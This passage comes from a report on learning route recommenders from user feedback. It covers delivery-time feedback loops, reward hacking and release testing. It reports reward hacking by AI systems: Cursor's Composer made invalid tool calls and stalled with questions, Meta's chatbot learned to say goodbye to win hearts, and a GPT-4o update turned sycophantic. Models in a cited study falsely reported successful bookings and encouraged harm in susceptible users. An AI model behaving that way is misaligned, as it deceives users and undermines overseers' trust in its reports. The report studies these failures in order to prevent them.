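Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare this passive user with two who hold back. One clicks less and less until they stop, and their opinion eventually returns to where it started. The other cuts back only when their opinion has moved by more than a chosen amount, so they keep the change within that limit without giving up the service. The researchers' proofs assume the platform always recommends the same item, and they used numerical experiments to study a platform that tries different items and then repeats whichever earned the most.

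Drivers can limit how much they use a navigation app, for example by finding their own way two days a week to keep their sense of direction. Samson and Sumi's driver who feared becoming dependent on the app had a similar motive. If the service treats these refusals as dislike of the route, it will start to recommend other roads, and the driver will refuse those just as often. A steady rate of refusal across very different routes is a sign that the driver is limiting the app's influence.

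A recommender can also withhold suggestions. Uğurel and Yabe simulate travellers who receive suggestions for places to visit. Their willingness to follow these changes with experience, and their trips add to congestion. Under one rule, the system suggests a place only if the visit is likely enough to be worth the trip. Under another, it does so only if the expected loss compared with the best available alternative is small. For example, a distant restaurant might bring a net benefit of 4 and a nearby café 5. The restaurant satisfies the first rule but fails the second if the largest acceptable loss is 0.5. The system can then suggest somewhere else or leave the choice to the traveller.

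Uğurel and Yabe also describe an earlier simulation in which suggestions made each person's visits more varied but concentrated visits overall on popular places. Route advice could similarly lead each commuter to try more roads while commuters as a whole crowd onto the few that the policy currently recommends most often. Individual trips would not reveal this, so a service also has to track how traffic is spread over the network.

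Conditions become even less stable when several learning systems share the same roads. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated self-driving cars learning their routes simultaneously, alongside human drivers. Even in very simple cases, standard algorithms often failed to find the best solution or needed long training, and human drivers could face longer trips. Competing navigation services would have a related problem, because each would train on traffic that the others were changing.

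### Delivery riders and shrinking time limits

*外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System"), Lai Youxuan's (赖祐萱) 2020 investigation for the magazine *Renwu*, describes a feedback loop with more serious consequences at the Chinese food delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me. A former Meituan station manager recalled that the longest time allowed for a 3-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riders who were late lost pay.

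A rider in Guizhou said the navigation had sent him the wrong way along streets several times, once for almost 2 kilometres. A video blogger who worked as a rider for a few days found that the app gave walking directions, which ignore one-way rules, and calculated the delivery time from the shortest route. A rider in Shanghai estimated that riding against the traffic saved five minutes per order.

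Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had interviewed nearly 100 riders, described the loop to Lai. Riders hurry to avoid penalties, and the platform records their shorter delivery times. The algorithm trains on these records and shortens the time limits again.

In an invented example, a legal trip takes 30 minutes and an illegal shortcut saves five. The system sets the limit two minutes above the average recorded time.

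| Riders who take the shortcut | Average time | New limit | Legal trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 min | 32 min | On time |
| Half | 27.5 min | 29.5 min | Late |
| All | 25 min | 27 min | Late |

Once more than 40% of riders take the shortcut, the others can no longer arrive on time legally. They have to break the rules too, which lowers the time limit further. The log would record riders following the recommended route and delivering quickly, although many of them would prefer a slower, safer trip. Unlike the coerced acceptances discussed earlier, these acceptances also make it harder for other people to refuse.

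Sun's account is plausible, but it rests on interviews, not the platforms' data. Engineers at the platforms declined to discuss the system with Lai. The station manager said the platform had announced cuts to the limits three times, so managers may have decided on some of the cuts directly. Competition for customers and better assignment of orders could also have shortened delivery times.

The platforms responded quickly to the report. According to Chuang (2020), a publication on China that translated the report into English, Ele.me let customers offer riders an extra five or ten minutes. Critics said that this shifted responsibility to customers. Meituan announced that it would give riders eight minutes of flexibility, extend delivery times in bad weather and halt orders when necessary. Riders pointed out that the unrealistic directions remained. In November 2020, the Chinese government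 published antitrust guidelines for large technology companies, and the Cyberspace Administration warned companies against making consumers "prisoners to algorithms".

Two years later, the newspaper Legal Daily (2022) reported that delivery times were still based on shortest routes that included wrong-way stretches. One part-time rider who had tried to obey the traffic rules delivered an order 11 minutes late and lost 3.8 yuan of a 4.8-yuan fee.

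Extra time can help as long as the platform does not later cut it. In the invented example, eight more minutes would leave legal riders on time even if everyone else took the shortcut, though it would not correct the directions. A more reliable design would calculate limits only from routes that are legal for the rider's vehicle, and exclude trips with illegal stretches from the data that determine the limits. Shortcuts could then no longer reduce the time other riders get.

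A navigation app for car drivers can have a milder version of the same problem. If drivers speed along route C through the residential streets, the app learns a shorter travel time for C and recommends it to more people. Capping the recorded speeds at the legal limit before using them to predict travel times would prevent this.

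## When the policy learns to win acceptance instead of serving the traveller

A traveller accepts a route before making the trip, so acceptance depends on the benefit the traveller expects rather than the benefit the route delivers. A policy trained on acceptances can therefore raise its reward by raising expectations, or by suggesting routes that people accept whether or not the routes help them. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task better.

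The evidence comes from a coding agent and chatbots with real users, language models trained on simulated users, and an experiment with 200 people. The route examples are invented.

### Expected and realised benefit

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to value advice. The foresight value is the benefit the user expects after hearing the advice. The hindsight value is based on outcomes that the adviser's words cannot change. An adviser can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic.

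For a commuter choosing between a suggested route and the default route, the two values are

expected benefit = default time − time shown + preference

realised benefit = default time − actual time + preference.

The commuter's preference is the number of extra minutes they would accept to drive the suggested route, and it is negative if they dislike that route. They accept the suggestion if the expected benefit is positive. The expected benefit exceeds the actual benefit by however many minutes the app understated the trip.

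*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, defines reward hacking as optimisation that achieves high predicted reward without correspondingly high true utility. This can happen when a route recommender overestimates how many people will accept a route, but users' later responses will correct that error. It can also happen when people accept a route that turns out badly for them, and in that case more acceptances will reinforce the error.

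### An arrival time that is too optimistic

Suppose roadworks slow route B to 32 minutes, while route A, the default, takes 30. Commuters fall into four equal groups, with preferences for B of −3, 0, 3 and 6 minutes. Their realised benefits from taking B would be −5, −2, +1 and +4 minutes, so half of them should take it.

The policy recommends B and also controls the time on the screen, which can be 32, 29 or 26 minutes.

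| Time shown for B | Acceptance rate | Average benefit per request |
|---|---|---|
| 32 min (correct) | 50% | +1.25 min |
| 29 min | 75% | +0.75 min |
| 26 min | 100% | −0.50 min |

At first, the policy shows each time equally often. It then learns by policy gradient, with a reward of +0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection, and the average reward as the baseline. Ignoring chance variation, training with a learning rate of 0.05 and 120 requests per update proceeds as follows.

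| Updates | Share of requests showing 26 min | Acceptance rate | Average benefit per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 75% | +0.50 min |
| 1 | 51% | 83% | +0.21 min |
| 2 | 68% | 89% | −0.05 min |
| 3 | 80% | 94% | −0.22 min |
| 4 | 87% | 96% | −0.31 min |

After two updates, the average commuter would be better off without the app, even though the acceptance rate has risen with each update. The policy has no information about the actual travel time. It can raise acceptance just by displaying different travel times and repeating the ones that people accept.

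Regular users may eventually notice and add six minutes to whatever the app shows. Half of them then accept when it shows 26 minutes, which they read as 32, but none accept when it shows an accurate 32, which they read as 38. The policy now has to keep understating the time to get any acceptances from them, and newcomers who believe the displayed time still end up worse off.

### Easy acceptances and missing rejections

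A policy can also raise its reward without misleading anyone, by recommending what the user would do anyway. Suppose a commuter accepts the default route 95% of the time, but accepts a route that is five minutes faster only 55% of the time. Under the same rewards, recommending the default earns an average of 0.70 and saves no time, while recommending the faster route earns 0.30 and saves an average of 2.75 minutes per request.

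One fix is to give zero reward when the recommendation matches the default. The faster route then has the highest reward, 0.30, and the policy recommends the default only when it has no alternative that at least a quarter of users would accept.

The policy can also gain reward by avoiding recommendations that are likely to be rejected. Suppose the app can ask a question, such as whether to avoid tolls, without penalty. If the best route has a 20% chance of acceptance, recommending it gives an average reward of −0.05, while asking gives 0. The policy will ask even when the answer would not change the route. The service can prevent this by giving one reward for the whole request, however many questions the app asks, and counting a request that ends without a route as a failure.

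Finally, a policy can benefit when the log drops events. Suppose that of 100 users who see route C, 30 follow it, 20 choose another route and 50 close the app in the first minute. If the service discards the last group, C's acceptance rate appears to be 60%, as high as A's, and its average reward is 0.35. That average would be 0.175 if the service gave those 50 cases zero reward, and 0.05 if it counted them as rejections.

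Zero is thus a safe default only when it is the lowest possible score. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such a scale in a testbed for AI agents that learn after deployment. A simulated user scores each piece of work from 0 to 1, and work without a valid output file gets 0, a rule meant to prevent reward hacking.

Some missing responses have causes unrelated to the route, so a navigation service can compare how often responses are missing for each route. If half the users who see C close the app and hardly any who see A do, the route is probably the reason.

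### Cursor's Composer

Two of these problems have occurred in Composer, a Cursor coding agent that learns from live use. Composer edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle like the one Cursor first used for Tab. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions and takes about five hours. Cursor releases a new version only if a set of tests shows no significant regressions.

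Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so those calls never received a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

A model can learn a behaviour from examples that the training process discards. One explanation is that when the policy gradient penalises one action, it makes every alternative more likely. On a hard task, ordinary attempts keep getting penalised while broken calls, which are discarded, never are, so the broken calls become more likely.

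The second problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking. According to Jackson and colleagues, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

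Cursor also reports gains from this training. In A/B tests, which compare versions on separate groups of users, Composer 1.5 improved on three measures:

- the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%
- dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%
- the delay before responses fell by 10.3%.

The first measure reflects actual benefit better than immediate acceptance does, because a programmer can still delete a bad edit after trying it. But Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and the results do not isolate the effect of the two repairs.

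### Chatbots trained on users' approval

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta trained a chatbot to win users' approval and measured what else changed. The signal was a heart emoji, which users attached to about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions. Across ten earlier chatbot versions that had not been trained directly on hearts, the average score the model gave each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real users' reactions.

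They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

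Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

The 9.7% increase in hearts was real, although its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. But hearts, which had been an accurate way to compare chatbots before training, became less reliable once they were a training goal. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when a response is sufficiently helpful. Their experiment added the rewards together, so enough expected hearts could make up for a less helpful answer.

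OpenAI encountered a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

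An example with invented numbers shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer gets 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the ratings' weight exceeds 25%.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began a full rollback on Monday.

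In an earlier note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The update also included newer data and changes to memory, and OpenAI did not publish a separate test of each change, so it is unknown how much effect the thumbs ratings had.

### Users who are easier to mislead

Average approval can hide harm to a small group of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to treat susceptible users differently. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model, labelled the best-rated ones as positive examples and the worst-rated ones as negative examples, and trained the next version on them.

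In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it reported the error. The model instead learned to say falsely that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to continue as if it had not tried to book anything.

In another setting, users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. Some had a background that suggested they were gullible or dependent, and these users rewarded encouragement. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from cues in the conversation and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

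The usual safeguards only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. When a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little, and did not differ from the original model's when only 2% of users were susceptible.

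These results depend on how the researchers wrote the simulated users, so they do not show how often this would happen in practice. Later evidence from real conversations supports one of the assumptions, that people sometimes approve of responses that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* examined over 500,000 rated conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. A classifier flagged those in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

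Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the classifier often identified such cases by users' expressions of regret. Still, the pattern fits the distinction between expected and realised benefit, since users rated advice lower once they had seen it go wrong and stayed satisfied if they never noticed a problem.

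### Asking after the outcome

If people judge advice better after seeing its results, a service can wait for the results before asking for feedback. Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping chatbot. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see the full product details. The customer's benefit was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

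The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer learned how the purchase had turned out. A language model played the customer and simulated the outcomes. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero. The chatbot claimed, for instance, that products had 8K resolution when none did. With ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

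They then tested both versions on 200 people recruited online, who had set requirements and chose from prepared questions.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on decisions to return the product | 0.64 | 0.23 |

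A company that looked only at the first row would have found almost no difference between the two versions. The participants risked none of their own money and learned the outcome at once, so the experiment is weaker evidence about purchases or trips whose flaws take longer to appear.

A navigation service can measure the outcome instead of simulating it, because a trip usually ends within the hour and the phone records how long it took. But drivers are poor judges of how long another route would have taken, so the service should compare the measured time on route B with the times of other cars that drove route A in the same period. The policy should not write the summary at the end of the trip, because it could learn to raise ratings by exaggerating the time saved.

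The penalty for a regretted trip also has to be larger than the penalty for a rejection. In the roadworks example, half of the commuters are glad they took B whichever time the app shows, so understating the time only turns rejections into regretted trips. If both penalties are 0.25, all three displays earn an average reward of 0.25, and the reward doesn't favour the correct time. If the penalty for a regretted trip is 0.75, the displays of 32, 29 and 26 minutes earn 0.25, 0.125 and 0, so the correct time, 32 minutes, gets the highest reward.

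### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are "less forgiving", so each attempt at reward hacking in effect becomes a bug report. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

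The first part of this argument has some support. Simulated training has its own problems, and Cursor reports that training a later model, Composer 2.5, on many synthetic tasks led to unexpected reward hacking. Real use also helped expose the GPT-4o problem, since OpenAI decided to act after two days of monitoring usage and feedback from its full user base.

But the condition about the reward is in dispute, and users' responses alone were not enough in these cases. Users may well have disliked Composer's broken tool calls, but Cursor's training process discarded those examples. Cursor noticed that Composer was asking too many questions because it tracked how often Composer made edits. Meta's users gave more hearts to the chatbot that kept saying goodbye, and the first users of the GPT-4o update seemed to like it.

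Users can expose reward hacking if they see the bad outcome, connect it to the advice, and can respond in a way that affects the reward. Programmers often meet these conditions because faulty code tends to fail when they run it. A driver who arrives six minutes later than the app predicted can also notice the problem. But a driver who takes a slow route and arrives exactly when predicted can't tell that another route would have been faster, and will look satisfied in the log.

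### What a policy that only ranks routes can still do

Many of the chatbot problems can occur only if the system writes text. A recommender that only ranks routes, and whose displayed times come from a separate model, cannot flatter a driver, invent a successful booking or say goodbye early. It can still produce some of the same results through its choice of routes.

| Mechanism | Policy that controls text or displayed times | Policy that only ranks routes |
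|---|---|---|
| Flattery and false claims | Possible | Not possible |
| Optimistic arrival times | Can understate the time for any route | Can favour routes whose times the separate model underestimates |
| Recommending the default | Possible | Possible |
| Avoiding likely rejections | Can ask questions or discourage the trip | Only if it may return no route |
| Exploiting dropped events | Possible | Can favour routes on which dissatisfied users close the app |
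| Treating susceptible users differently | Can adapt its message to each user | Can give worse routes to users who accept anything |

The second row matters most for an ordinary navigation service. Suppose two alternatives to A both take 32 minutes and commuters like them equally, but the travel-time model predicts 32 minutes for one and 26 for the other. By the earlier figures, half of commuters accept the first and all of them accept the second. A policy trained on acceptances will learn to recommend the second, although nobody programmed it to understate travel times.

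This can happen even if the travel-time model is right on average across all roads, because the policy selects the routes whose times the model underestimates. Engineers should therefore compare predicted and measured times separately for the routes the policy recommends. If those trips regularly take longer than predicted, the engineers should correct the predictions before the next update.

A ranking policy can treat compliant users worse if it has access to each user's history. For a driver who accepts every route, acceptance earns 0.75 whether the route is good or bad, so any other goal in the reward determines which route the driver gets. If the reward also includes relieving a crowded road, diverting one driver takes about 1.05 requests on average among drivers who agree 95% of the time, but two among those who agree half the time. The policy would learn to send the detours to its most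 trusting users. A monthly limit on each person's extra minutes would spread the detours more evenly.

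## Testing and releasing each update

OpenAI's sycophantic update looked good in offline tests and a small live test, but the company later had to withdraw it. A service that keeps retraining its policy therefore needs several kinds of checks and a quick way to restore the previous version.

The evidence on releases comes from simulations, an online experiment with 280 people, EU law and systems deployed in other industries. The route examples are invented. The account of forgetting is based on how neural networks learn, because no navigation service appears to have published measurements of it.

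### From a batch of responses to a release

For a route recommender, one release could go as follows.

1. Freeze a batch of responses. The engineers copy all records from a set period, such as one week, after its last trips have ended. They then leave the batch unchanged so that they can repeat every test.
2. Update a copy of the policy on most of the batch. The version in service stays as it is.
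3. Test the copy on the remaining records, using propensity weighting to estimate how users would have responded to its recommendations.
4. Test it on fixed trips with known good answers. These could be 2,000 requests for which local experts have marked good and unacceptable routes, including trips past closed roads, to hospitals and in snow. One unsafe recommendation stops the release.
5. Release the copy to a small share of requests, such as 1%.
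6. Compare it with the old version over the same days, on measures chosen before the test.
7. Extend the release in steps, or roll it back. The old version stays ready throughout.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a similar cycle in Horizon, a Facebook platform that learned when to send notifications. Horizon's engineers first check whether the problem needs reinforcement learning. If nothing in the current state helps to predict the next state, a simpler method is enough. Horizon also stores measurements such as clicks and activity separately and combines them into a reward only during training, so engineers can change the reward without collecting new data.

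Six statistical methods then estimate the new policy's value from the logs, and a policy that passes goes to a fraction of users. In live tests, the notification policy at first performed about as well as the system it replaced, then improved as daily retraining added responses to its own decisions. A new route policy that shows no gain in its first week may likewise need more data on responses to its own recommendations.

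In the production systems covered by Rawat's survey, the learned part typically controls one narrow component of an existing system and improves results by about 1% or 2%. Reported gains in simulations and tests on past data are often tens of percent. Most of the figures from live systems come from the companies themselves, which have less reason to publish failures than successes.

Small gains take a lot of data to detect. If 57.5% of users accept the old version's recommendations, a test needs about 116,000 trips per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% relative improvement. A service in one small city may never collect enough trips on a single release to detect a gain that small, so it should use the live test mainly to look for serious harm.

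### When logged data ranks policies wrongly

A policy can change the conditions it will face, and the log may contain few examples of those conditions. Rawat simulated a shop that offers discounts to 40 customers, one after another. Generous discounts lead later customers to expect more, so the best policy is to offer almost none. The task was to use 500 logged sequences to rank six policies, with a model that predicts each policy's long-run reward.

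| Source of the log | Correlation between estimated and true ranking | Reward lost by choosing the top-ranked policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| One existing policy with some random choices | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| A mixture of seven past policies | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The true gap between the best and worst policies was 0.34, so the errors in the first two rows were serious. The log of random discounts covered every possible action, but the discounts kept customers' expectations high. The best policy spent 75% of its time at expectation levels lower than almost any in the log.

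Propensity weighting did not solve the problem because the weights multiply over 40 decisions, so a few sequences dominated the estimate. For the best policy, the random log provided about as much information as 1.5 sequences. A recommender that makes one decision per trip avoids this multiplication, but its recommendations still affect traffic. If every past version sent most cars along route A, the log contains little data on how route B performs when half the cars use it. Responses from several different past versions cover more traffic conditions, and the live test has to cover the rest.

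### How often to update

Deployed systems are updated at intervals ranging from seconds to weeks. According to Rawat, the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi updates its estimates of the value of having a driver in each location every ten seconds. Horizon retrains daily. DeepStock, which orders stock for more than 100,000 products at Alibaba, retrains about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. DiDi can update this often partly because each update changes only a table of values, which a conventional program then uses to match drivers with passengers.

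Short batches are noisy. Suppose that on the commuter's journey, A and B each get 50 responses a day and have true acceptance rates of 60% and 55%.

| Length of batch | Responses per route | Chance that B looks better than A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 31% |
| 10 days | 500 | 5% |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 0.3% |

A very short batch also misses outcomes. If it closes at 09:00, it will include a commuter's tap on B at 08:50 but not their later arrival.

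Engineers can take many training steps on a long batch, such as a month of responses, but the data is on-policy only for the first step. Traffic and roads may also have changed since the start of the month.

Frequent small updates are a compromise, because random errors in successive batches partly cancel out. A weekly cycle is a reasonable starting point for a route recommender because it covers every day of the week and leaves time for nearly all trips to finish. Road closures and travel times change too quickly for a weekly cycle, so a separate system should update them within minutes.

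### Limiting the change per update

A penalty for moving away from a reference policy limits how far one batch can change the recommendations. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies give every route the same probability and grows as they differ. If training maximizes the average reward minus β times this distance, each route's new probability is proportional to

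reference probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose the reference policy shows each of the commuter's routes a third of the time. Their average rewards are 0.35 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.05 for C.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The choice of reference matters as much as β. If each update uses the previous version as its reference, the policy can keep changing. With β = 0.5, ten such updates on the same rewards raise A to 0.73 and cut C to 0.002. If the reference stays fixed, A remains at 0.41 no matter how many updates follow.

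A simpler limit caps how much each route's probability can change in each release. Suppose the policy shows A on 80% of trips, B on 15% and C on 5%, and a batch of false responses makes C look best. Without a cap, the policy might switch entirely to C and lose about 2,775 acceptances in 10,000 trips. If C can gain only 10 percentage points, all taken from A, the loss is 300. The cap also slows good changes, so raising a route from 20% to 100% would take eight releases.

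Meta used a related safeguard to tune the formula that sets bids for advertisers. According to Rawat, training lowered the predicted value of bids that were poorly represented in the log, so the policy could not gain from optimistic predictions that had not been tested. In Meta's simulator, a weight of 0.1 on this penalty gave stable learning and a gain above 0.5%. A weight of 1 left little improvement, while 0.01 and 0 caused abrupt swings. The version with a weight of 0.1 went live and improved Meta's main measure by 0.17% and 0.16% in two tests that each lasted a week.

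YouTube limited the influence of each logged choice by capping its propensity weight at about 20. When engineers raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%.

### Forgetting winter roads

A neural network uses the same internal numbers for many situations, so training on one season can change its recommendations for another. Suppose a model predicts approval of route C, which crosses a hill, by adding a snow effect to a base value. After the winter, the base is 0.45 and the snow effect is −0.25, so the model correctly predicts 20% approval in snow. It predicts 40% for route A, so it recommends A.

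In summer, 70% of users approve of C, and training on their accurate responses raises the base to 0.70. No summer trip involves snow, so the snow effect stays at −0.25. At the first snowfall, the model predicts 0.70 − 0.25 = 45% approval for C and recommends the hill, because the summer training has overwritten its earlier winter estimate.

Replay prevents this by mixing old records into each new batch. When the model is fitted to trips from both seasons, it gets a base of 0.70 and a snow effect of −0.50, which restores the correct 20%. The service should draw a set number of records from each season and type of weather, because if snowy trips make up 3% of the store, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 30. Engineers also have to remove records for roads that have since changed.

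DeepStock's 90-day window would be risky for a route recommender without replay, because on 1 December the window would contain no responses from before September.

A reference policy can also protect old knowledge. The service can keep a version that performed well last winter and penalise the new one for differing from it on stored requests from snowy days. This doesn't require the old responses. However, it also preserves the old version's mistakes, and it would penalise a justified change if the city began to clear snow from the hill. Engineers should therefore renew the reference each spring. They should also run the fixed snow trips in August, when there is still time to repair the policy before winter.

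### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn from new data. Many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative. If a unit's weights drift until its input is negative for every request, it receives no training signal and stops learning. Weights can also grow so large that an ordinary training step hardly changes the network's output.

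Rawat's survey discusses plasticity loss, a practical problem in deep reinforcement learning, alongside primacy bias, in which a network relies too heavily on its earliest experience. With either problem, a route recommender's policy could appear to have finished improving, but it might then take months to recommend a new bridge that users quickly came to like.

Engineers can test whether the network has lost plasticity by training a new one from scratch on the stored responses. If the new network predicts last week's responses better, the old one has probably lost plasticity. The service can then switch to the new network, or reset only the old network's inactive units and continue training it. A network trained from scratch has learned only from the stored responses, so it has to pass the tests on all the fixed trips before release.

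### Comparing versions on shared roads

An ordinary A/B test assumes that the version one group of users gets doesn't affect the other group, which is false when both drive on the same roads.

Suppose 1,000 drivers can take a main road or a bypass. The main road takes 20 minutes plus 1 minute for every 50 cars, and the bypass always takes 35 minutes. The old policy recommends the main road to everyone, while the new one sends half of its users to the bypass. If everyone follows the advice, the average times are as follows:

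| Drivers on the new version | Old version's users | New version's users | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 min | – | 40 min |
| 10% | 39 min | 37 min | 38.8 min |
| 50% | 35 min | 35 min | 35 min |
| 90% | 31 min | 33 min | 32.8 min |
| 100% | – | 32.5 min | 32.5 min |

The new version saves 7.5 minutes per driver when everyone uses it. An A/B test would show a gain of 2 minutes with 10% of drivers on the new version, no difference with 50% and a loss of 2 minutes with 90%. The test understates the saving because drivers on the old version also benefit when others leave space on the main road. An A/B test can also make a bad policy look good. In the earlier example of Braess's paradox, a driver who took the new link saved 2 minutes, while total travel time rose by 26 minutes.

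Competition had a large effect in Alibaba's advertising auctions, where each advertiser's bids raise costs for others. Rawat reports that a learned bidding policy increased purchases per unit of cost by 35% for ten advertisers with no keywords in common. With a thousand competing advertisers, the gain was 6%. A version that also rewarded each bidding program for the group's results gained 13%. The tests involved different advertisers, so competition may not explain the whole drop from 35% to 6%.

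A switchback experiment avoids the problem by giving the whole area one version at a time and alternating between versions. In the road example, it would compare 40 minutes with 32.5 and find the full gain. DiDi tested its dispatch system this way in five cities for two weeks, switching every three hours, and measured a 1.3% rise in drivers' income. Published switchback tests cover areas such as ride-hailing and building control, but none appears to cover route advice.

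The main difficulty is carryover, because cars that set out under the old version are still on the road after the switch. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes this as interference across time. In the road example, if the new version had no effect for the first 45 minutes after a switch, engineers would measure a gain of only 1.9 minutes over a one-hour period and 5.6 minutes over a three-hour period. They can discard the data from just after each switch. The testers of BCOOLER, a system that controls cooling in buildings, alternated it daily with the existing controls and dropped the first two hours of data after each change.

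Longer periods reduce carryover but leave fewer comparisons. Two weeks contain 112 three-hour periods but only 14 one-day periods. Thousands of trips in one period share the same weather and accidents, so they provide much less evidence than thousands of independent trips. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) uses a simulation of a ride-hailing service to examine how period length and the assumed duration of carryover affect the chance of detecting the effect of a price change.

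The order of the versions should be random within each time of day. If they strictly alternated every three hours, there would be eight periods a day, so the new version would run during the same hours every day and might never run in the morning rush. A switchback also can't measure slow changes in trust or habit, because the same drivers use both versions. To measure those changes, the service can assign whole towns with little traffic between them to different versions for several months.

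### What to monitor

Acceptance rate can rise while a policy gets worse, so the service needs other measures during the test and after full release.

| Measure | Warning sign | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Realised time minus promised time | It grows on recommended routes | The policy favours routes whose times the app underestimates |
| Complaints per 1,000 trips | They rise while acceptance stays steady | Users accept routes and regret them later |
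| Safety events, such as hard braking or entering a closed road | They become more frequent | The safety filter has a gap, or traffic has moved to harder roads |
| Share of informative recommendations | It falls | The policy is collecting easy acceptances for default routes |
| Spread across routes | It narrows | The policy has stopped exploring or is crowding one road |
| Results by user group | One group does worse while the average improves | The policy is serving some users at the expense of others |

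These signs can have harmless causes, so they are reasons to investigate. Complaints may rise because of roadworks or fall because a new screen hides the complaint button. Comparing both versions over the same period helps rule out such causes.

In DiDi's test, drivers' income rose by almost 2% in one city but fell by 0.7% in another, and averages hid such local losses. A team testing a route recommender should likewise report results by district, and separately for new users, frequent users and people who accept almost everything.

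To measure the spread across routes, the service can square each route's share of recommendations, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result, called the effective number of routes, is lower when recommendations are concentrated on fewer routes. It is 3 when three routes are recommended equally often and about 1.5 when their shares are 80%, 15% and 5%.

Serious safety events are too rare for a small test to rule out. If 5,000 trips pass without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per 10,000 trips, at 95% confidence. The service therefore has to watch for more common signs of danger, such as sudden U-turns, and keep watching after full release. It should set limits on these signs in advance that trigger an automatic rollback. BCOOLER has a similar fallback for single decisions, returning control to the building's existing system when it finds no safe action.

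### Whether users can tell that an update helped

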